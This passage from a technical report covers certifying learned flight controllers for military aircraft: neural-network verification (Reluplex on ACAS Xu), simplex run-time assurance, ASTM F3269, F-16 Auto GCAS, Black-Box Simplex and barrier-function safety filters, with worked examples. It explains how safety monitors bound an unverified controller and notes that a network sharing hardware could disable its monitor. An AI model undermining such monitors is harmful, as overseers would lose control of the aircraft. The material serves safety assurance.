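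A comparable standard for reinforcement learning would have to set requirements for the simulator, the reward and the choice of opponents. It would also have to require tests of whole flights, because one poor command changes every input that follows. The ODD is harder to justify in combat than on a runway, since an enemy pilot has an incentive to push the aircraft into conditions its developers did not foresee. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, at Delft University of Technology, conclude that existing rules provide no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning even in air transport.

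A developer could try to get around the restriction by using supervised learning to train a second network to imitate the first. The first network's outputs would serve as the right answers, but matching them would show only that the second network was a good copy, not that the original flies safely.

None of these documents binds a military authority, but an authority could accept parts of them as methods of compliance. Capdevila Llompart's 2023 thesis on military certification, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found that military work on the subject lagged behind civil work. Its case study applies EASA's approach to a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling. Like the runway network, that system estimates positions that have true values, so it fits the civil framework much better than a combat policy does.

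### Proving that no input breaks a rule

Formal verification does not depend on how anyone trained the network. The solver, a program that searches for a proof, needs only the weights and a rule to check. The rule usually has the form

$$\forall x \in X:\; N(x) \in Y$$

For every input $x$ in a region $X$, the output of the network $N$ must lie in a permitted set $Y$. For instance, $X$ might contain every state in which the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and descending steeply, and $Y$ every command that raises the nose. A solver either finds an input that breaks this rule, which is useful to the developer, or proves that none exists. Such a proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, which tests can only sample.

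The difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons, each of which can be on or off. Once the solver fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, which is quick to check over a simple region.

Take a network with one input $e$, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, e), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -e), \qquad u = h_1 + h_2$$

The rule is that the command $u$ must never exceed 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives 2, which does not prove the rule. The solver therefore splits on the sign of $e$. If $e$ is positive, $h_2$ is zero, and if $e$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero. In both cases $u$ is at most 1, so the rule always holds. The first estimate was too high because the two neurons are never on together.

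Two cases were enough here, but $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Solvers avoid most of them by first computing the range of each neuron's total over the region. A neuron whose total is always positive or always negative needs no split. Solvers can also skip a group of cases once a rough limit shows that they all satisfy the rule. These shortcuts often work very well, but they do not remove the worst case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time.

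### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system's designers model collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions with uncertain results, and compress the resulting policy into a set of networks. This reduced the policy from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

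Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and their speeds. Five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One rule was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for every network on which Katz and colleagues tested the rule. It found counterexamples to some other rules and ran out of time on a few.

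The ACAS Xu networks became the standard benchmark for the field. Queries that took Reluplex hours now often take seconds, partly because a region with only five inputs is easy to divide into smaller pieces. But ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because it has few inputs, small networks and a table of intended answers.

### What the tools can handle now

By 2025, verification tools in the field's annual competition were working on image classifiers with millions of parameters. Most of their proofs cover only a tiny region of inputs, such as all the images that differ from one photograph by a barely visible amount. A tool that succeeds on such a classifier may therefore fail on a much smaller controller if the proof must cover the whole flight envelope.

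Safety in flight also depends on a sequence of commands, each of which affects the next input. If $f$ is a model of how the aircraft moves and $w_k$ stands for wind, sensor error and other disturbances at step $k$, then

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\, N(x_k),\, w_k\big)$$

A closed-loop proof has to show that no sequence of states starting in an approved region reaches an unsafe state. Tools usually compute a set that contains every possible next state, then repeat the calculation from that set. Each set is slightly larger than necessary, and the excess accumulates until the calculation can no longer rule out a crash, even if the aircraft would be safe.

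Typical benchmarks for these tools have controllers with tens to hundreds of neurons, up to about a dozen state variables, and a few seconds of motion. Some researchers avoid the long calculation by finding a function that measures how far the system is from its target and proving that the function's value falls at every step. A single proof covers unlimited time, but the published examples are mostly small systems, such as a pendulum or a drone moving in a vertical plane. A dogfight involves two manoeuvring aircraft, and one minute at ten commands a second would take 600 steps.

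Developers can make a network easier to verify by simplifying it, but this discards information. To use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, the runway network's developers reduced each image from 128 by 256 pixels to 8 by 16. Very large models still cannot be verified directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe scaling problems when researchers try, and recommends concentrating proofs on smaller components and the interfaces between them.

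### The written property and the aircraft model

A solver proves only that the network follows the rule someone wrote, which may not be the rule the aircraft needs. Following the rule about raising the nose below 1,000 feet could stall an aircraft that is already flying slowly, so a network could satisfy the rule in every state and still crash the aircraft.

Most research on the ACAS Xu networks checked single pieces of advice, which did not establish that an aircraft following the advice over time would avoid a collision. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this closed loop. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the prototype networks led to a collision.

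A closed-loop proof depends on the accuracy of the model $f$. If the model assumes a certain weight and the aircraft takes off with heavier weapons, the proof no longer applies. Engineers can allow for this by widening the range of disturbances $w_k$, but that makes the proof harder and may make it impossible. Most solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds its results, so a proof with a very small margin might not hold for the code on board.

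Zheng and colleagues point out that a verified property gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. For an AI pilot, the easiest requirements to write are limits, such as an altitude floor or a maximum load. A programme can enforce these limits in flight through run-time assurance instead of proving that the network will always stay within them.

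## Switching to a verified controller: the simplex architecture

In the most direct form of run-time assurance, an unverified controller flies the aircraft until a monitor predicts danger, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. Engineers call this the simplex architecture. It is useful because a team that cannot verify a neural network for dogfighting may still be able to verify a backup controller that pulls the aircraft up. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on how to upgrade control software safely while the system is running. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aerospace and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

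Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its university partners, divide the control side of a simplex system into these parts:

- The unverified controller computes commands that serve the mission.
- The recovery controller continuously computes commands that would bring the aircraft back to safety.
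- The monitor compares the aircraft's state, and sometimes the unverified command, with the safety limits.
- The decision logic selects one of the two commands, and a switch sends it to the aircraft.

The architecture appeals to people who have to certify networks because the monitor can work from the aircraft's position and projected path, without information about how the network chose its command.

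### The safe set and the switching rule

A monitor must act before the aircraft breaks a limit, because an aircraft cannot stop or turn instantly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At 31 metres the wingman is still obeying the rule, but may be closing too fast to avoid breaking it. If the closing speed $v$ is 20 m/s and the wingman can reduce it at a rate $a$ of 5 m/s², the wingman needs $v^2/2a = 40$ metres to stop closing, so the monitor must act by the time the separation falls to 70 metres.

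The tutorial therefore separates the allowed states, which satisfy the limits now, from the safe set $S$, which contains the states from which the aircraft can go on satisfying them. For the wingman, every separation $d$ of 30 metres or more is allowed, but a closing aircraft is in the safe set only if

$$d - 30 \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A simplex system usually has only one or a few recovery manoeuvres, so its safe set is smaller than the aircraft's full abilities would permit. For example, if the aircraft could avoid a mountain by turning hard but not by pulling up, its state is outside the safe set of a system that can only pull up.

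The switching rule is to keep the unverified command only if it leaves the aircraft in the safe set:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{network}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{network}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the present state and $F$ predicts the next one. If the aircraft starts in $S$, it stays there, because either $F$ predicts that the next state is in $S$ or the recovery controller takes over. $S$ contains only states that the recovery controller can keep safe. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would hold even for a controller that produced random numbers.

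Switching at the edge of the safe set depends on an accurate prediction, an exact measurement of the state and an immediate switch, and a real aircraft has none of these. Engineers therefore add a buffer inside the edge, so that the system switches early enough for the recovery to succeed even with the longest delay and the largest sensor error the design allows for.

Designers can find the edge of the safe set in two ways. An explicit method calculates the whole set before flight, so the monitor only has to look up the current state. This becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. One common F-16 model has 16 state variables, and dividing each into ten ranges would produce $10^{16}$ cells. An implicit method simulates the recovery manoeuvre in flight, starting from the aircraft's predicted next state, and switches if the simulated path comes too close to a limit. It needs more computing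 power on board, and Hobbs and colleagues note that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

The recovery also has to end in a state where the aircraft can remain safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so designers often end its recovery in a circle at a safe height. A pull-up alone is enough only if a competent pilot or controller is ready to fly the aircraft afterwards.

### A dive and a pull-up

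Consider an aircraft diving towards flat ground at 200 m/s, 30 degrees below the horizontal. Its recovery controller pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g across the flight path. (A pilot would feel about 5 g, since the wings also have to support the aircraft's weight.) At constant speed the pull-up follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{200^2}{4 \times 9.81} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ m}$$

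and before levelling off the aircraft loses

$$R(1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 137 \text{ m}$$

If sensing, computing, switching and rolling upright take one second in total, the aircraft descends another $200 \sin 30^\circ = 100$ metres first. The monitor must therefore act at 237 metres or higher, and more than 40% of that height is due to the delay. Other dives need very different heights:

| Dive | Lost in one second of delay | Lost in the pull-up | Lowest switching height |
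|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s at 30° | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| 250 m/s at 30° | 125 m | 213 m | 338 m |
| 200 m/s at 60° | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m |

A fixed altitude floor would be a poor trigger, because 237 metres would be too low for the steep dive and 683 metres would rule out much safe low flying.

Now suppose that the height estimate has a random error, constant throughout each dive, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The designer can add a margin to the 237 metres, but the margin also causes false alarms. Suppose that in some dives the unverified controller would start its own 4 g pull-up at 300 metres and level off safely at about 163 metres, while in others it would not pull up at all.

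| Margin added to 237 m | Chance of a late recovery when the controller would not pull up | Chance of a needless recovery when it would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 0.08% |
| 20 m | 16% | 1.6% |
| 40 m | 2.3% | 13% |
| 60 m | 0.13% | 44% |
| 80 m | 0.003% | 80% |

Changing the margin alone can't make both needless and late recoveries rare, but better equipment can. With an 80-metre margin, halving the delay would cut needless recoveries from 80% to about 5% without making late ones more likely. More accurate height measurement would help similarly.

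The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake. Hobbs and colleagues compare a fighter with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm does almost no harm. But an unnecessary pull-up in a fighter can ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

### Handing control back

Once the recovery controller has taken over, the decision logic needs a rule for returning control to the network. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. In the dive, this could happen a moment into the pull-up, and the network might then push the nose down again. Such rapid switching, called chattering, wears out actuators and can upset the aircraft.

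A latched system stays with the recovery controller until it meets a separate release condition. The condition could be that a fixed time has passed, that the aircraft has reached a particular state, such as a steady climb well above the trigger height, or that a human operator has given permission. Longer latching is usually safer but takes more time from the mission. If the network has failed altogether, there is no point in returning control to it, so the recovery controller needs a way to get the aircraft home or end the flight safely.

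Another remedy for abrupt switching is a safety filter, which modifies the network's command instead of replacing it.

### The ASTM standard

The main published standard for these systems is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the American standards body ASTM. The standard, first published in 2017, is mainly for uncrewed civil aircraft. The standard's term for the unverified controller is "complex function", which covers any component that has not been through accepted design assurance, including a neural network or a part bought from the car industry.

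Four types of verified component surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for disagreement between sensors. A safety monitor evaluates the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both, and selects which function controls the aircraft. A switch carries out the selection. One or more recovery functions supply the alternative commands. The switch must pass on commands from exactly one source at all times, and a recovery function must have its output ready when it is selected.

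The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one, called the predefined bounds, is the limit the aircraft must never cross. The inner one is the monitor's trigger threshold. The complex function flies the aircraft while it stays inside the threshold. A recovery function flies it between the two boundaries, and may either bring it back inside the threshold or hold it safely where it is. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the run-time assurance system has failed, regardless of what the complex function did. In the worked example, the outer boundary is hitting the ground, and the trigger threshold is 237 metres plus the margin.

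ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification, but gives no figure.

Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the protection works. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble, and $D_{R_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ can deal with it, the coverage is

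$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

If a monitor works at all speeds up to 600 knots but the pull-up needs at least 200 knots, the coverage is 200 to 600 knots. To let the network fly slower than that, the designer would have to add a low-speed recovery. The formula alone overstates coverage, because it would include a state in which the monitor detects an approaching aircraft but the only available recovery is for avoiding the ground. The standard addresses this by separately requiring the monitor to select a suitable recovery function.

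The verified components need as much assurance as the job performed by the complex function they bound. Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the standard, explain that if the job is level A, these components must also reach level A. In that case, the programme still has to do the most demanding software certification, but on simpler software for which the usual evidence exists.

Like the civil documents on machine learning, F3269-21 does not bind a military authority. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks directly.

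### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has flown a simplex system on operational fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The system contains no machine learning, and its unverified controller is the human pilot. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example in the standard and points out that a licensed pilot may still be disoriented or unconscious.

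| Part of a simplex system | ASTM's name | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | Complex function | Pilot |
| Monitor and decision logic | Safety monitor | Comparison of a predicted pull-up with the terrain |
| Recovery controller | Recovery function | Autopilot that rolls upright and pulls 5 g |

The monitor uses the implicit method. It combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain and repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as this path touches the terrain profile, which includes a buffer. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls about 5 g and ends the recovery when the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 version always uses this manoeuvre instead of computing the best escape for each situation, because a single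 manoeuvre is easier to verify and pilots already know it from training.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

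Preventing collisions was, surprisingly, only the system's third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, if the aircraft is refuelling in the air, or if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. To avoid interfering, it must stay inactive during landings and let the pilot switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

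Researchers in a 1995 study decided what counts as a nuisance by having pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They measured how much time remained before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time left is not a nuisance, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the worked example, which includes one second of delay, this allows the system to act between 237 and 387 metres. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

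Lockheed Martin's page on the system, *Auto GCAS*, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. On 2 December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the latest public count, at least 13 airmen and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel's F-16s will receive the system. Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so either no saves have been confirmed since then or nobody has updated the total. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

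This record is strong evidence that a military authority can trust automatic software to take control of a fighter from its pilot. It is weaker evidence about supervising a neural network, because a trained pilot rarely comes close to flying into the ground, whereas a network might come close many times in one flight. The 1.5-second limit also reflects human comfort. In the worked example, a network that reliably pulled up at 300 metres would be flying safely, but a monitor tuned for pilots could interrupt it every time.

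The third reason is the order of priorities. When a sensor fails, Auto GCAS can safely do nothing because a pilot is still flying. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same rule would leave the network flying without protection. The aircraft's designers would need a different response, such as another recovery controller that does not use the failed sensor.

### Several monitors and one aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft must avoid more than the ground, so NASA extended Auto GCAS into the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which Hook and Skoog describe in the presentation *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. EVAA has separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and emergencies that require a forced landing. The designers preferred several simple monitors to one large one because each is easier to verify and the failure of one need not disable the rest.

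Two monitors can require different manoeuvres at the same time, for example when an aircraft is about to hit a hillside and leave its permitted airspace. Each monitor therefore reports the consequence of the violation it predicts, and a component called the Moral Compass selects the most serious. Its rules of behaviour set out when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Hook and Skoog also added an integrity manager, which checks the system's health, and a second switch, which keeps the monitors useful in an emergency when some of their inputs have degraded.

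Hobbs and colleagues point out a drawback of handling dangers in order of importance. EVAA might pull up to avoid the hillside, cross the airspace boundary during the pull-up, and only then turn back. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin took this approach in a system that protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft, but integration costs more and takes longer. In the modular design, the difficult part to verify is the component that chooses between monitors. If it chooses the wrong one, the aircraft could crash even though every monitor passed all of its own tests.

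The architecture has flown on several aircraft. *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a presentation by MTSI, a contractor that worked with the NASA team, describes a government-owned version that has demonstrated forced landings and avoidance of the ground, other aircraft and bad weather. A military version would need its own ranking of priorities. NASA's rules put human life above the aircraft, but a military service would also have to decide, for example, whether to risk letting an uncrewed fighter cross a border to save the aircraft.

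### Checking the recovery in flight

Classic simplex assumes that engineers can prove the recovery controller safe in advance. This is easy enough for a pull-up over flat ground, but not for a manoeuvre that keeps fifteen aircraft apart. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the proof by checking each recovery plan in flight before the aircraft needs it.

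At each step the unverified controller proposes one command. A planner, also unverified, adds further commands that should leave the aircraft safe indefinitely. A verified decision module then simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module sends the first command to the aircraft and stores the rest as the new backup plan. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards the sequence and carries out the next command of the old backup plan.

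The proof of safety is that the decision module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. This holds even if the controller and the planner both produce nonsense, provided the decision module is correct.

A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, but it would prevent the aircraft from doing anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem. If the unverified controller always leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan, then the unverified controller always stays in control. Practical planners do not always find a safe plan, so some unnecessary interventions will remain.

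The method was tested on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a large circle, flying towards the centre at 807 feet per second, and each tried to reach the far side. The planner was a version of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, with every aircraft running the networks against every other. The networks were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, so mistakes were likely. The decision module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, and its first backup plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

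| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three and fifteen aircraft, the module made a dangerous system safe. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. With four aircraft, the networks were already safe but took unnecessarily wide detours, and Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended straight lines.

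The results come from a simulation in which the aircraft behaved exactly as the decision module's model predicted. In a separate test with simple robots, the module did allow for sensor error and disturbances by computing every state the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. Those robots followed much simpler equations than an F-16 does, and Mehmood and colleagues describe this kind of calculation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

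Simulation speed is another obstacle. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, which falls to under four times for fifteen aircraft simulated one after another. The module made a decision every two seconds, so it could have simulated only about seven seconds of flight between decisions, and the aircraft needed almost two minutes to cross the circle. Faster code and parallel processors would help a great deal. Without them, the system would stay safe but keep falling back on old plans.

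The module also plans for all the aircraft together. An enemy aircraft would not follow the plan, so the module would have to allow for every manoeuvre the enemy might make. At close range, this could leave the module with no acceptable plan.

### What simplex leaves to verify

The people who developed these methods say that a programme still needs some evidence about the network, even though the safety argument works for any unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller, and ASTM advises designers not to use it to make up for poor design.

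Their warning follows from the fact that real recoveries sometimes fail. If the network triggers a recovery $\lambda$ times per flight hour, and each recovery fails with probability $p$, then the aircraft is lost through such failures at a rate of

$$\lambda_{\text{loss}} = \lambda\, p$$

Suppose one recovery in 10,000 fails. A network that triggers a recovery every 10 hours would lose an aircraft every 100,000 hours on average, while one that triggers a recovery every 1,000 hours would lose one every 10 million hours. The monitor and recovery controller are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the network.

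The calculation also shows why simplex is so useful: it replaces a hopeless requirement for the network with two requirements that a programme might meet. Flight testing could never directly demonstrate a rate of one loss in 10 million hours, but 3,000 hours without a recovery would show, with 95% confidence, that the network triggers a recovery less than once in 1,000 hours. Engineers could support the figure for failed recoveries with conventional design assurance and about 30,000 successful recoveries, most of them in simulation.

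The two figures are not independent, however, because the chance that a recovery fails depends on how the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe set. Under a network's control, it might arrive there inverted, at high speed, or in some other state that the recovery tests hardly covered. Retraining the network could therefore change both figures. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. This is right if recoveries never fail, but in a real system the programme should at least measure again how often and in what states the new network triggers a recovery.

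If the network shares a computer with the monitor, it could also disable the protection, even while flying well, by crashing the computer or using up the processing time that the monitor needs. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting unverified controllers on separate hardware and setting a time limit after which the system proceeds without them.

Evidence about the network still has value in a simplex design, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that a programme can claim partial credit for it. The programme does not need to prove that the network will never fly the aircraft into the ground, as long as the monitor covers that danger and the recovery works. Simplex does not protect against dangers that no monitor covers, so for those the programme needs the same evidence about the network as it would without simplex.

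## Correcting commands instead of switching: safety filters

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in control and changes a command only as much as safety requires. If the controller commands a hard turn towards a boundary, a simplex system replaces the turn with a recovery manoeuvre, whereas a filter may just make the turn gentler. The best-developed method is active set invariance filtering (ASIF). A set of states is invariant if an aircraft that starts in it stays in it, and the filter actively adjusts commands to make the safe set invariant.

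### The smallest safe change

At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem, which Hobbs and colleagues write in this form:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{network}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

From the commands $u$ that the aircraft can carry out and that satisfy every barrier constraint $BC_i$, the filter selects the one closest to what the network requested. There is usually one constraint for each danger. If the network's own command satisfies them all, it passes through unchanged. This is called a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in the command. Computers can solve small ones very quickly.

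Each constraint comes from a barrier function $h(x)$, a number calculated from the aircraft's state $x$. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside, so the filter has to stop $h$ from falling below zero. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo proved that, for smooth motion, it is enough if $h$ never decreases at the edge itself. That rule is awkward in practice because a computer checks the state at intervals, and the aircraft could be just inside the edge at one check and outside at the next. Engineers therefore apply a condition throughout the safe set:

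$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero when $h$ is zero. The aircraft may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly $h$ may fall. At the edge $\alpha(h)$ is zero, so $h$ must not fall. If $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, with time in seconds, the condition guarantees that $h$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-0.5t}$ after $t$ seconds, a bound that never reaches zero.

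### A wingman closing on its leader

Suppose that a wingman must stay at least 150 metres behind a leader flying at constant speed. The wingman is closing at $v = 40$ m/s and can slow down at up to $a = 5$ m/s². If $d$ is the separation, a suitable barrier function is

$$h = d - 150 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This is the distance left after subtracting the 150-metre limit and the 160 metres the wingman needs to stop closing. The edge of the safe set is therefore at 310 metres.

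At 330 metres, $h$ is 20. If the wingman slows at a rate $u$, the separation is still shrinking at 40 m/s, but the stopping distance is shrinking too:

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,u = -40 + 8u$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes

$$-40 + 8u + 0.5 \times 20 \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \ge 3.75 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If the network asks for a deceleration of 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 3.75. If the network asks for 4.5, the filter does nothing. The minimum depends on the separation:

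| Separation, closing at 40 m/s | $h$ | Least deceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 390 m | 80 m | 0 |
| 370 m | 60 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 350 m | 40 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 330 m | 20 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 310 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

If the network never commanded braking, the filter would begin braking at 390 metres, build up smoothly to about 4.7 m/s², and let the wingman settle towards 150 metres. A simplex system without a buffer would start braking only at 310 metres, at the full 5 m/s².

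The designer chooses $\alpha$. At 2 per second the filter would not intervene until 330 metres and would then brake more sharply, while at 0.1 per second it would start intervening at 710 metres.

The simpler function $h = d - 150$ would not work. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on the deceleration commanded at that moment, so the filter could not control it by adjusting that command. The stopping-distance term solves this for a wingman flying straight. Turning is harder because an aircraft has to roll before its path bends, so the command affects its position only through several intermediate steps.

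In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) compare three ways to build a barrier for this case. One treats $\dot h + \alpha(h)$ as a new barrier function and applies the condition again, which brings the next layer of motion into the formula. They found that the barrier must be built carefully for the filter to use speed, pitch and roll together. In simulation, their filters kept an aircraft away from both another aircraft and a geofence (a boundary in the air) at the same time.

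### Filtering compared with switching

| | Switching | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Command jumps to the recovery manoeuvre | Command changes gradually |
| Computing on board | Look up the state or simulate one recovery | Solve an optimisation problem at every step |
| What engineers must prove | The monitor, switch and recovery manoeuvre work | A safe command always exists, and the solver finds it in time |
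| Effect on the mission | Rare but complete interruptions | Earlier and more frequent corrections, often small |

Because of the mathematics behind a safety filter, small changes in the aircraft's state or in the network's command normally produce only small changes in the filter's output, whereas switching can chatter between two very different commands.

Safety filters vary widely in how much computation they need. For the wingman, the optimisation reduces to taking the larger of two numbers, and Molnar and colleagues also get an exact formula by combining all their limits into one constraint. An implicit filter, which finds the safe set by simulating a backup manoeuvre in flight, needs much more computation because it must also calculate how every point on the simulated path would move if the present state were slightly different. For the F-16 model with 16 state variables, that means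 tracking 256 additional numbers along the path.

A filter's safety is usually harder to prove. Engineers can test a single pull-up thousands of times, but a filter can produce a continuous range of corrections, so the safety case depends much more on a correct barrier function. Rowanhill and colleagues, who built an argument for MIL-HDBK-516C around a filter, require evidence that engineers derived each barrier correctly, that their models of the aircraft and its disturbances are adequate, and that they know the delays. But the safe set can be larger, because it does not depend on one fixed manoeuvre.

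*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested how switching and filtering affect a mission in which a simulated small spacecraft docks with a larger one under speed limits that tighten as it gets closer. The study added each kind of protection to agents that had learned to respect the limits. Without protection, these agents broke a limit in only about one step per attempt. The switching system intervened about once per attempt, while the filter intervened in about 135 of 794 steps. Nearly all of the filter's corrections were therefore unnecessary, but they did little harm, since the agents docked in 68% of attempts with the filter and 69% without it.

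However, a badly matched filter can make the mission fail. In a three-dimensional version of the task, an implicit filter changed every command that similar agents gave. The agents docked in 80% of attempts without the filter and in 3% with it.

### Where the guarantee fails

The wingman's barrier function assumes that the leader holds its speed. If the leader brakes at 2 m/s², the wingman can reduce the closing speed at only 3 m/s² and needs 267 metres to stop closing. The true edge of the safe set is then at 417 metres, and a filter that puts it at 310 metres cannot guarantee the separation. A robust barrier function accounts for the leader's braking by requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. When the disturbance enters the equations linearly, the filter only has to check the extreme cases, here the leader's strongest braking and strongest acceleration.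 The wingman must then begin slowing much earlier, even when the leader is flying steadily.

Some aircraft models do not fit a quadratic program, because the command enters their equations in a more complicated way. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) develops a barrier for one such model, for use with reinforcement learning. The barrier combines protection against stalling, flying too fast and descending below a floor.

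Actuator limits cause a related problem. Suppose the wingman can slow at only 4 m/s², but the filter's designers assumed 5. The filter would still start braking gently at 390 metres, but near the end it would command more braking than the aircraft could deliver. The wingman would come within about 139 metres of the leader, breaking the guarantee. The simplex system would let it come within 110 metres, because it waited until 310 metres to brake.

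Molnar and colleagues warn that clipping the safe command to the actuators' limits loses the formal guarantee, as does relaxing the barrier constraint to fit those limits. Their own proof leaves out actuator limits, and they tuned their filter so that its commands stayed reasonable in simulation. For the guarantee to cover the limits, the designer has to build them into the safe set, as the wingman's barrier does with $a$.

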